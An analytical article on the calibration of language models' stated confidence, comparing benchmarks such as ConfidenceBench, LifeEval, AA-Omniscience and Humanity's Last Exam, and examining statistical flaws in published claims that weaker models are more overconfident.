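- The first knows enough to answer 60 of 100 questions. It gets 54 right and 6 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 6/46, or 13%.
- The second knows enough to answer 90. It gets 81 right and 9 wrong, and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 9/19, or 47%.

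Both models follow the same rule, and 10% of the answers from each are wrong. The second has a higher hallucination rate only because it declines fewer questions. The hallucination rate therefore can't be used to rank models by calibration unless they have similar accuracy.

#### The newest models

The current version of the benchmark dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions, after Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It must therefore have given wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, out of the 21% it didn't get right. Its hallucination rate is thus about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. As the example of the two models shows, a model with such high accuracy can have this rate and still be well calibrated. The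 entry is for a set-up with a fallback, so another model may have answered some of the questions.

Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%. Google's rates fell sharply from a year earlier, when Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, according to *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, from the technology news site The Decoder. The change in the questions is unlikely to explain such a large drop, because the rate ignores questions that a model gets right. But the rate doesn't measure how many questions Gemini 4 declines that it could have answered correctly, so it has to be read together with accuracy.

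OpenAI's models have improved too. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its accuracy also rose by four points, so it didn't simply become more reluctant to answer. These figures are for the old question set, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded GPT-6 Astra.

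None of this shows whether answers that one of these models gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. ConfidenceBench and the Atlas could be used to check this, at least partly, but they only cover models up to early 2026, so anyone choosing between the newest models on calibration will have to run the test themselves.

### Where the rankings agree

Ten models appear in both ConfidenceBench and the Atlas. The table adds GPT-5, and gives hallucination rates from late 2025 where they are available.

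| Model | Brier score, ConfidenceBench | AUROC, Atlas | Hallucination rate, AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 0.806 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 | 0.765 | |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 0.777 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 0.798 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 0.795 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 0.708 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 0.712 | 88% |
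| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 0.728 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 0.773 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 0.655 | |

The first two columns agree moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (our calculation) across the ten models they share. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first in both, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks last. This is fairly strong evidence about those two models, because the questions had almost nothing in common and the measures reward different things.

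The middle of the ranking depends much more on the metric. Claude Sonnet 4 is fifth of the ten on AUROC but ninth on Brier score. It got only 57.8% of the ConfidenceBench questions right, and its confidence was too far from that level, which worsens a Brier score but doesn't affect AUROC. Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from second on Brier score to sixth on AUROC, partly because its high accuracy doesn't raise its AUROC.

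Whether Claude Opus 4.5 counts as an improvement in calibration depends on the benchmark and the metric. It had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy of the five models in KalshiBench, and the second-highest AUROC of the ten models in the Atlas. On ConfidenceBench, its ECE was worse than that of the older Opus 4.1, but its Brier score was better.

Hallucination rates agree with the other two comparisons for some companies but not for others. The two Claude models with a published rate declined to answer more readily than the two Gemini 2.5 models and also had better Brier scores. GPT-5's stated confidence was among the most informative on ConfidenceBench, but when it didn't answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time, even though the prompt invited it to decline. A user of GPT-5 would probably have learned more by asking for a confidence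 figure and setting a threshold than by relying on the model to decline questions it couldn't answer.

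## How calibration differs between benchmarks

The same model can be overconfident on one benchmark and underconfident on another. In one study, GPT-4o overestimated its accuracy by almost 50 percentage points on logic puzzles and underestimated it by 14 on reading questions, although the prompts were nearly the same.

Michael and colleagues preregistered their main analyses and gave six question sets to 11 models from five developers. Three sets are multiple-choice: science questions (SciQ), reading questions from the SAT (the American college entrance test), and logic puzzles from the LSAT. BoolQ contains true-or-false trivia questions. In HaluEval, models estimate how likely a given answer is to be right, and about half of the given answers are false. LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues designed, contains questions about a person's age at death.

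We averaged the published results of the 11 models on each set:

| Question set | Questions after cleaning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic puzzles | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0 | +25.5 |
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9 | +16.8 |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4 | +10.5 |
| LifeEval | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6 | +7.2 |
| SciQ | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0 | −5.2 |
| SAT reading | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0 | −12.4 |

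Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was overconfident on the two easy sets at the bottom.

The reported mean confidence is 88%, and the reported accuracy is 79%. Weighting the table by the number of questions gives 81% and 72%, so both published figures appear too high, but the gap is still nine points. Weighting each question set equally reduces the gap to seven points. BoolQ and HaluEval supply more than two thirds of the questions, and a study that used only SciQ and the SAT would have found these models underconfident. The nine-point gap therefore reflects the choice of questions as much as the models.

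The same question set can be easy for one model and hard for another. On the LSAT puzzles, four models got 95% to 97% right, and their mean confidence of 94 was close to their accuracy. The other seven got 29% to 45% right with a mean confidence of 78, so they were overconfident by 41 points on average. The average across all eleven models, +25.5, therefore describes neither group. The prompt also limited written reasoning to 100 words, a serious handicap on these puzzles for models that don't work through the problem before replying.

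### Confidence that moves too little

The pattern in the table is the hard-easy effect that psychologists found in people: confidence responds to difficulty, but not enough.

Suppose a model's average confidence changes by only half a percentage point for each point of change in its accuracy, and the two are equal at 75%. On a benchmark where it gets 95% of questions right, its average confidence is 85%, so it is underconfident by 10 points. On a benchmark where it gets 35% right, its average confidence is 55%, so it is overconfident by 20 points. The difference comes from the questions, since the relationship between confidence and accuracy is the same on both benchmarks.

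If a model can't reliably tell whether a question is hard, its confidence will stay near some usual level, which is too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Unlike some explanations of human overconfidence, it doesn't require vanity or a wish to impress. Michael and colleagues add that a model may lack relevant knowledge without having any sign that it is missing, which would raise its confidence on any test.

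Comparisons between benchmarks can easily exaggerate how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. If a model scores badly on a question set by chance, the set will look harder and the model more overconfident, even if its confidence is well calibrated. The risk is greatest with small sets. To avoid it, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model's own score.

### LifeEval, step by step

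LifeEval provides such a measure. Each question goes through these steps:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and a minimum age, for example an American man who has lived at least 25 years.
2. The model guesses his age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within a given margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. It might answer 78 with a confidence of 0.35 for a margin of five years.
3. The researchers look up the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age. From these they work out how many men who reach 25 die between 73 and 83.
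4. That share is the model's score on the question. A confidence of 0.35 is right if 35% of such men die within the range.

The calculation in step 3 multiplies the chance of surviving to each age by the chance of dying at that age, then adds up the results. For example, suppose a woman has reached 98, and the chance of dying is 25% at 98, 30% at 99 and 35% at 100. She dies at 98 with probability 0.25, at 99 with probability 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225, and at 100 with probability 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.184. A guess of 99 with a margin of one year therefore scores about 0.66.

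The tables also give the best possible guess for each question and the score it would get. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as 1 minus that score, so difficulty doesn't depend on any model's answers. A wider margin makes a question easier and changes nothing else about it. The prompt states the margin, which also shows the model how hard each question is.

The models' confidence still rose too little as the margin widened. With a margin of one year, their mean confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the chance of being right was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points, while the chance of being right rose by 82.

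### Why nearly fixed accuracy is informative

On most benchmarks, a model may have a lower ECE simply because it answered more questions correctly. That is much less likely on LifeEval, where any sensible guess scores close to the maximum possible, which averages 56.8%. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, so large differences in calibration among those ten must come from their confidence.

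| Model | Type | Score | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2 | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1 | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | chat | 54.5% | 59.8 | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 53.8% | 63.6 | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 53.5% | 72.0 | 0.185 | 0.87 |
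| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 53.0% | 79.8 | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The last column shows how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as much as the true chance of success does, and 1 means that confidence hardly changes as the true chance falls. Claude Haiku 3 stated about the same confidence whether the margin was one year or twenty.

The five reasoning models averaged a score of 54.2% and an ECE of 0.037. The six chat models averaged almost the same score, 52.8%, but their ECE was about four times as high, at 0.150. Confidence also correlated much more strongly with the true probability among the reasoning models (0.94 against 0.48). An ordinary benchmark could not have shown how much of such a difference came from accuracy.

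LifeEval doesn't show that reasoning itself is the cause, because the two groups also differ in age, size and training. The labels are also imprecise. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 are classed as reasoning models but scored like the chat models on the LSAT puzzles, so their extended reasoning may have been switched off. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored like the reasoning models, although it is classed as a chat model.

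Some models may also have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the 11 models, check their reasoning for signs of specific table values. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3, but in under 1% of those from GPT-4o and the Claude models. A memorized table would supply both the right guess and the right confidence, so the results for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 may partly reflect memorization.

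Claude Sonnet 3.7 is the better test of whether memory of the tables explains differences in calibration. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 on the 692 questions where its reasoning showed no sign of the tables. Claude Haiku 3's ECE was 0.270 on 731 such questions, although the two models' scores differed by less than two points. Memory of the tables can't easily explain that difference in ECE.

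### Three models compared with people

People also show the hard-easy effect, and *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares how models and people adjust to difficulty. It tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA, which was written by people who had or were working towards a PhD. The human results came from work that the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy published in 2008.

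The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. When Xu and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence level together, GPT-4o got 94.8% right in high-school biology, with an ECE of 2.9 points, and 35.0% right in expert chemistry, with an ECE of 48.5 points. If nearly all of the chemistry error was overconfidence, as is likely at such low accuracy, GPT-4o's mean confidence there was still about 83%, only roughly ten points lower than in biology, although its accuracy was 60 points lower.

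Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with free-text answers on 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% on Natural Questions to 31% on SimpleQA, but its mean confidence rose from 77 to 87.

The comparison with people is weaker because Moore and Healy's original questions weren't available, so the models answered different ones. School level is also a poor guide to how hard a test is for a model. All three models scored far higher in college biology (87% to 96%) than in high-school physics (49% to 72%).

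Xu and colleagues then asked models to estimate how many of ten questions they could get right, and had them answer the questions in response to a separate prompt. This lowered GPT-4o's ECE in expert chemistry from 48.5 to 16.1. But it also lowered confidence on easy questions, and Llama 3's ECE in college biology rose from 1.4 to 17.1. Whether the method improves measured calibration therefore depends on how many hard questions the test contains.

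The method cut GPT-4o's average ECE across nine results by 43%, from 23.2 with the ordinary prompt to 13.2 with the new one. The published figure for GPT-4o is 58%, but that is Claude 3's reduction, because the published averages for the two models are swapped.

Models can partly judge how difficult a problem is. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, models rated the difficulty of each problem. They solved about 67% of the problems in each of the two quarters they rated easiest, 59% in the next quarter and 38% in the hardest. Their ratings identified the hardest problems but were a weak guide to success on the rest.

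### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a deliberately hard set of 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, in fields from mathematics to classics. About three quarters of the questions need an exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options. Models state a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer, and the published figures are root-mean-square calibration errors.

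The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, that contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question advanced to expert review only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this filter.

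#### What the filter does to calibration

Selecting only questions that a model gets wrong would by itself make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 candidate questions and gets 800 right. If the organisers keep only the 200 it got wrong, its confidence on the finished exam is still 80%, but its accuracy is zero.

The effect is weaker for a model that wasn't used to filter the questions. Suppose a second model is just as well calibrated on the full 1,000 questions, again at 80% confidence, and gets 120 of the remaining 200 right. Its accuracy on those 200 is 60%, so it looks overconfident by 20 points. This apparent overconfidence will be larger if the new model shares more of its mistakes with the models used for filtering.

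The filter also lets in questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers one correctly is marked as having failed it. The benchmark then scores a confident correct answer to such a question as a confident error. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated this finding.

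The organisers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design", but they still interpret the high calibration errors as models failing to recognise questions beyond their ability. This is probably partly true, since GPT-4o was also badly overconfident on SimpleQA. But the exam's results don't show how much of the error comes from the models and how much from the filter.

#### The leaderboard

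On Scale Labs' current leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, all 22 models with an accuracy below 10% have calibration errors between 69 and 89. Among the ten most accurate models, the published errors range from 20 to 57. We matched some model names to the scores using Wikipedia's list, an earlier version of the Wikipedia article and the organisers' paper. The last column shows the error each model would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer, which we calculated as 100 minus its accuracy.

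| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |
| o3 (high) | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
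| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

Calibration error fell by 38 points from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Higher accuracy can account for the whole improvement, because the error would have fallen by 44 points if both models had always claimed certainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is only three points lower than constant certainty would give. The leaderboard's most accurate model, at 54.8% accuracy, has an error of 39, compared with 45 under constant certainty. The runner-up, at 46.5%, has an error of 20, compared with 54, so its confidence must be far from constant certainty.

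Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much calibration depends on the questions. It was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench, where it got 76% right. Here it got 34% right with a calibration error of 46, and was probably overconfident. The error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, but underconfidence is an unlikely cause, because the model would have had to give very low confidence to answers that were mostly right.

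The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that averages six tests of hazardous behaviour, one of which measures miscalibration on this exam. A model can therefore improve its risk score by answering more questions correctly, without changing how it states confidence.

#### Two models with the same accuracy

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 have almost the same accuracy on the exam, so accuracy can't explain why Gemini's calibration error is 72 and o3's is 34. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3's mean confidence was 55, compared with 93 for its predecessor, o1. Its confidence scores were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100, but its accuracy was much the same at every level of confidence. Replacing those scores with random numbers from 0 to 100 gave an error of 36, barely worse than o3's own 34. So o3 had the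 lower error because it stated lower confidence, even though its scores didn't help to identify its right answers.

(The published errors are probably slightly too low. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, yet for o1 the gap is 85 and the error 83. Two of the other three models that Han and colleagues tested show the same problem, by two or three points. The calculation seems to leave out some answers, but this is far too small to affect the comparison with Gemini.)

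Lower confidence becomes a disadvantage when the questions are easy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, o3 got 96.7% right with a mean confidence of 84% and a calibration error of 24. The smaller o4-mini had an error of only 3 on GSM8K, but its error on Humanity's Last Exam was 57, higher than o3's. When the prompt also asked o3 to explain its confidence figure, its error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9, although o3 didn't give the explanation.

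Michael and colleagues' results show the same reversal for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models' accuracy differs by less than 1.5 points on each of the six question sets.

| Question set | Accuracy, o3 and Gemini | Overconfidence, o3 | Overconfidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 52%, 52% | +1.7 | +8.0 |
| LifeEval | 54%, 54% | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| BoolQ | 86%, 85% | −3.5 | +14.5 |
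| LSAT logic puzzles | 97%, 97% | −15.0 | +1.5 |
| SciQ | 98%, 98% | −15.4 | −2.2 |
| SAT reading | 98%, 99% | −22.1 | −6.1 |

o3 is closer to its accuracy on HaluEval and BoolQ, and Gemini on the three sets where both models get nearly everything right. LifeEval is a tie. A comparison that used only SciQ would rank Gemini far ahead, and one that used only Humanity's Last Exam would rank o3 far ahead. Someone choosing between them needs to know how hard their own questions will be.

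#### The revised exam

The exam has changed several times. In April 2025 the organisers fixed the set at 2,500 questions, after removing flagged errors and questions that models could answer with a web search. On 17 September 2026 they released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a separate set that they keep updating. This version includes corrections from outside experts and replaces some of the easy questions with harder ones from a reserve.

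Correcting a wrong answer key raises measured accuracy and so lowers apparent overconfidence, while making questions harder has the opposite effect. Because HLE-Rolling differs from the original exam in both ways, calibration errors from the two are not comparable, even for the same model.

### Memorised questions

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers in training, which researchers call contamination. This raises its accuracy, and if its stated confidence doesn't rise to match, it looks less overconfident than it would on new questions. Michael and colleagues think SciQ's answers are even more likely than the life tables to have been in the training data. Some of the underconfidence on SciQ may therefore come from memorised answers that the models gave with only ordinary confidence.

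Humanity's Last Exam has been public since January 2025, so the developers of later models had access to it. The organisers' paper therefore lists those models separately, and the organisers keep a private question set to detect models that do well only on the public questions. But the leaderboard has no results from the private set. If newer models have memorised some of the public answers, part of their lower calibration error comes from memorisation. KalshiBench's questions about later events avoid this problem, but they test forecasting rather than knowledge.

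### Answer formats

The answer format limits how overconfident a model can look. A model that knows nothing gets about half of true-or-false questions right by guessing, so even if it is completely certain of every answer, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by only 50 percentage points. For a model that guesses, this gap can reach 80 points with five options and almost 100 with free-text answers. The high calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam are possible partly because most of its questions are not multiple choice.

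Benchmarks also differ in how they ask for confidence, which may affect calibration. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option on SciQ, the SAT and the LSAT, but for a single number on BoolQ, HaluEval and LifeEval. On average, the models were overconfident on all three single-number sets and underconfident on SciQ and the SAT. Having to give the other options some probability may lower the figure for the chosen one, much as listing four guesses did in Tian and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT. But SciQ and the SAT are also the two easiest sets, so separating the effect of format from that of difficulty would require asking the same questions in both formats.

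HaluEval measures a model's confidence in answers supplied to it, though the prompt tells the model that it wrote them. The benchmark's "accuracy" of 52.1% is the share of supplied answers that are true, so it is the same for every model. A model that spotted every false answer would state a confidence of 100 for the true answers and 0 for the false ones, for a mean of about 52. Claude Sonnet 4's mean was 95.7, so it must have accepted nearly all the answers, including false ones. This is a serious fault in a model that checks other models' work, but it isn't evidence of overconfidence in its own answers. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its own answers, it was underconfident by 5 points on SciQ and 16 points on the SAT.

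## Are weaker models more overconfident?

In most published comparisons, the less accurate models are also more overconfident. Much of this pattern arises because overconfidence is measured as confidence minus accuracy, and confidence hardly differs between models. The study that makes the claim most directly also seems to have misread one model's answers. A few comparisons that hold accuracy nearly constant do point to a real difference, but they cover few models.

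### Four models and 24,000 answers

Ghosh and Panday tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each model answered 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks, for 24,000 answers in all. The benchmarks were MMLU, TriviaQA, ARC (science questions), and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible of four endings to a short description. The models ran at temperature zero with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

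| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5 | +18.6 | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0 | +10.6 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9 | +27.0 | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7 | +72.4 | 0.726 |

Ghosh and Panday see a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect in these results. Kimi K2 was the least accurate model and by far the most overconfident, and they write that the better models "showed progressively better calibration". Claude Haiku 4.5 was underconfident on HellaSwag, with a mean confidence of 74.0 and an accuracy of 82.9%. They compare this result, the only underconfident one among the 16 pairings of model and benchmark, to the humility of human experts.

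Their own table doesn't quite fit this reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was better calibrated. Kimi K2 was slightly less confident than either Gemini model, and its overconfidence was 54 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's only because its accuracy was 58 points lower.

The large number of answers makes the estimate of each model's accuracy precise, but it does little to support a claim about how weaker models differ from stronger ones, because the study compares four models. Its significance tests also compare accuracy, not calibration.

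### Kimi K2's missing right answers

The next table shows accuracy on each benchmark. The last column gives the scores for the base version of Kimi K2 from Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2, Moonshot's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 92.0% | 92.6% | 88.3% | 43.6% | 95.7% |
| HellaSwag | 89.4% | 82.9% | 76.0% | 6.6% | 94.6% |
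| MMLU | 82.1% | 80.1% | 62.0% | 39.3% | 87.8% |
| TriviaQA | 60.3% | 45.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 85.1% |

Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, far below chance. Picking one of the four endings at random would get about 375 of the 1,500 questions right, give or take 17, and Kimi K2 got about 99. The wrong endings in HellaSwag were chosen to fool language models, so a weak model might do somewhat worse than chance, but the other three models scored between 76% and 89%.

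We therefore think the problem is in how the experiment read or scored Kimi K2's answers, a possibility Ghosh and Panday don't raise. Moonshot's figures aren't strictly comparable with theirs, because Moonshot tested the base model, usually with worked examples in the prompt. On most of these benchmarks, it also compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of reading a written answer, and its ARC figure covers only the harder part of that benchmark. But these differences don't normally lower a score by 50 to 90 points, and Moonshot reports 89.5% on MMLU for the version trained to follow instructions.

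The cause is hard to identify without the raw replies. Ghosh and Panday describe Kimi K2 as a reasoning model with extended thinking, but Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K2 Base*, describes the instruction-following version as "a reflex-grade model without long thinking". It isn't clear which version they used. Moonshot also warns that the model may write too much on hard reasoning tasks and be cut off. However, the experiment recorded confidence figures for Kimi K2, with a plausible mean of 95.7, so the cause is more likely to be the step that extracts or marks the answer.

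If Kimi K2 had achieved the scores Moonshot reports on all four benchmarks, its average accuracy would have been 90.8%. With the same confidence figures, its overconfidence would have been about 5 points instead of 72, making it both the most accurate and the least overconfident of the four models. These numbers combine two different experiments, so we don't suggest treating them as a finding, but they show how much the headline result depends on the scoring.

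Gemini 2.5 Flash may have a milder version of the same problem. Moonshot tested a preview version without extended reasoning and got 90.1% on MMLU, 28 points higher than Ghosh and Panday's result.

Without Kimi K2, the correlation between accuracy and overconfidence weakens from −0.98 to −0.46. Only three models remain, and if accuracy and overconfidence were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would still appear about 70% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least accurate of the three, is the most overconfident, but the least overconfident is the model with the second-highest accuracy.

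The difference in overconfidence between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is better supported. On ARC, their accuracies were within a point of each other, but Haiku's mean confidence was 93.7 and Gemini's was 99.9. On MMLU, their accuracies differed by two points and their confidence by 12. Haiku was less overconfident on both benchmarks, although it was the slightly weaker model overall. On TriviaQA, however, Haiku was overconfident by 42 points and Gemini by 40.

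### Two impossible standard deviations

Ghosh and Panday also praise Claude Haiku 4.5 for adjusting its confidence to the difficulty of the question, citing a standard deviation of 41.0, the highest of the four models. But confidence scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 86.0 can't have a standard deviation that large.

The limit follows from the definition of variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For any figure *x* between 0 and 100, *x*² is at most 100*x*, so the mean of the squares is at most 100*m*, where *m* is the mean.

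**Largest possible standard deviation = √(*m* × (100 − *m*))**

A model would reach this limit only by answering 0 or 100 every time. We calculated it for all four models:

| Model | Mean confidence | Reported standard deviation | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5 | 16.1 | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 41.0 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 95.7 | 9.4 | 20.3 |

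Either the calculation is wrong or some of the recorded confidence figures, perhaps only a few, lie outside the scale. If the program had recorded a year such as 1987 as the confidence figure in two of Haiku's 6,000 replies, an ordinary standard deviation of 22 would have risen to 41. The mean would have moved by less than a point, so an error of this kind wouldn't overturn the results in the main table.

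A wide spread of confidence scores wouldn't show good judgement, since a model could produce one by stating random numbers. A model with good judgement would be more confident when it was right, and the study found only weak links between confidence and correctness. The rank correlation was 0.17 for Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.16 for Kimi K2 and 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, did worst on this measure. Kimi K2, the supposedly incompetent one, did about as well as Haiku, though faulty marking would distort its figure here too.

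### What subtraction does by itself

Overconfidence is a model's average stated confidence minus its accuracy. If every model states the same average confidence, the less accurate ones must be more overconfident, and the correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is exactly −1, regardless of how else the models differ.

More generally, suppose mean confidence rises by *b* points for each extra point of accuracy from weaker to stronger models. Overconfidence then changes by *b* − 1 points, so the pattern disappears only if *b* is 1. If *b* is 0.5, which would be a sensible adjustment, weaker models are still more overconfident.

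A correlation between accuracy and overconfidence therefore can't be compared with zero. A fairer comparison is with the value we would expect if confidence had nothing to do with accuracy:

**Expected correlation = −*s* / √(*s*² + *t*²)**

Here *s* is the standard deviation of accuracy across the models and *t* is the standard deviation of their mean confidence. If *s* and *t* are equal, the expected correlation is −0.71. For Ghosh and Panday's four models, the expected correlation is −0.97 and the observed correlation is −0.98. Assigning the four mean confidence figures to the models without regard to accuracy would give almost the same result.

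We ran a larger test using the results Michael and colleagues published for 11 models. It covers the four question sets where models wrote their own answers and accuracy could vary freely.

| Question set | Accuracy and overconfidence | Expected if confidence were unrelated to accuracy | Accuracy and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic puzzles | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.43 |
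| SciQ | −0.53 | −0.42 | −0.15 |
| SAT reading | −0.36 | −0.55 | 0.29 |

Weaker models were more overconfident on all four sets, but the correlation is clearly stronger than expected only on SciQ, where nearly all the models got over 94% right. Much of the SciQ correlation comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model and the least accurate overall. Without it, the correlations are −0.37 on BoolQ, −0.13 on SciQ and +0.15 on the SAT.

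Other comparisons report the same pattern and call for the same caution. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions about Korea, found a strong correlation between models' performance and their calibration. It also found that models often stated nearly 100% confidence when they were wrong, which makes ECE little more than 100 minus accuracy. Across the 15 entries in ConfidenceBench, we calculate a rank correlation of −0.81 between accuracy and ECE, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that accuracy alone doesn't capture calibration.

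A model's size is a poor guide to whether it is weak in the relevant sense. In *KoSimpleQA*, two Korean-focused models with 14 and 8 billion parameters had ECEs of 0.615 and 0.641, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.714.

The overconfidence of weaker models is real. Perfectly calibrated models would show no link between lower accuracy and overconfidence, so the link proves that confidence doesn't keep up with accuracy from one model to the next. The comparison with Dunning and Kruger also implies that weaker models are worse at judging their own answers, which the link doesn't prove.

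### The same argument about people

Psychologists have argued about this problem in human data for over twenty years. In Kruger and Dunning's logic test, the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters of students both guessed that they had about 14 of 20 questions right. Because their guesses were so similar, the lowest scorers had to overestimate their results and the highest scorers had to underestimate theirs.

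In 2002 Krueger and Mueller proposed that regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect could together explain the result. Regression to the mean occurs because people's guesses are only loosely related to their scores, so those with extreme scores tend to make less extreme guesses. The better-than-average effect is the general habit of rating oneself above average.

An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose every student is equally skilled, with a 65% chance of getting each of 20 questions right, and everyone guesses a score of 14. The average score is 13, but luck spreads the scores, so the lowest quarter averages about 10.3 and the highest about 15.7. The lowest quarter then overestimates by 3.7 questions and the highest underestimates by 1.7, although nobody differs in skill or self-knowledge. The real students in those quarters were off by 4.6 and 2.9 questions.

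In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) also point to the limits of the scale. Someone who scores zero can only overestimate their result, and someone with full marks can only underestimate it.

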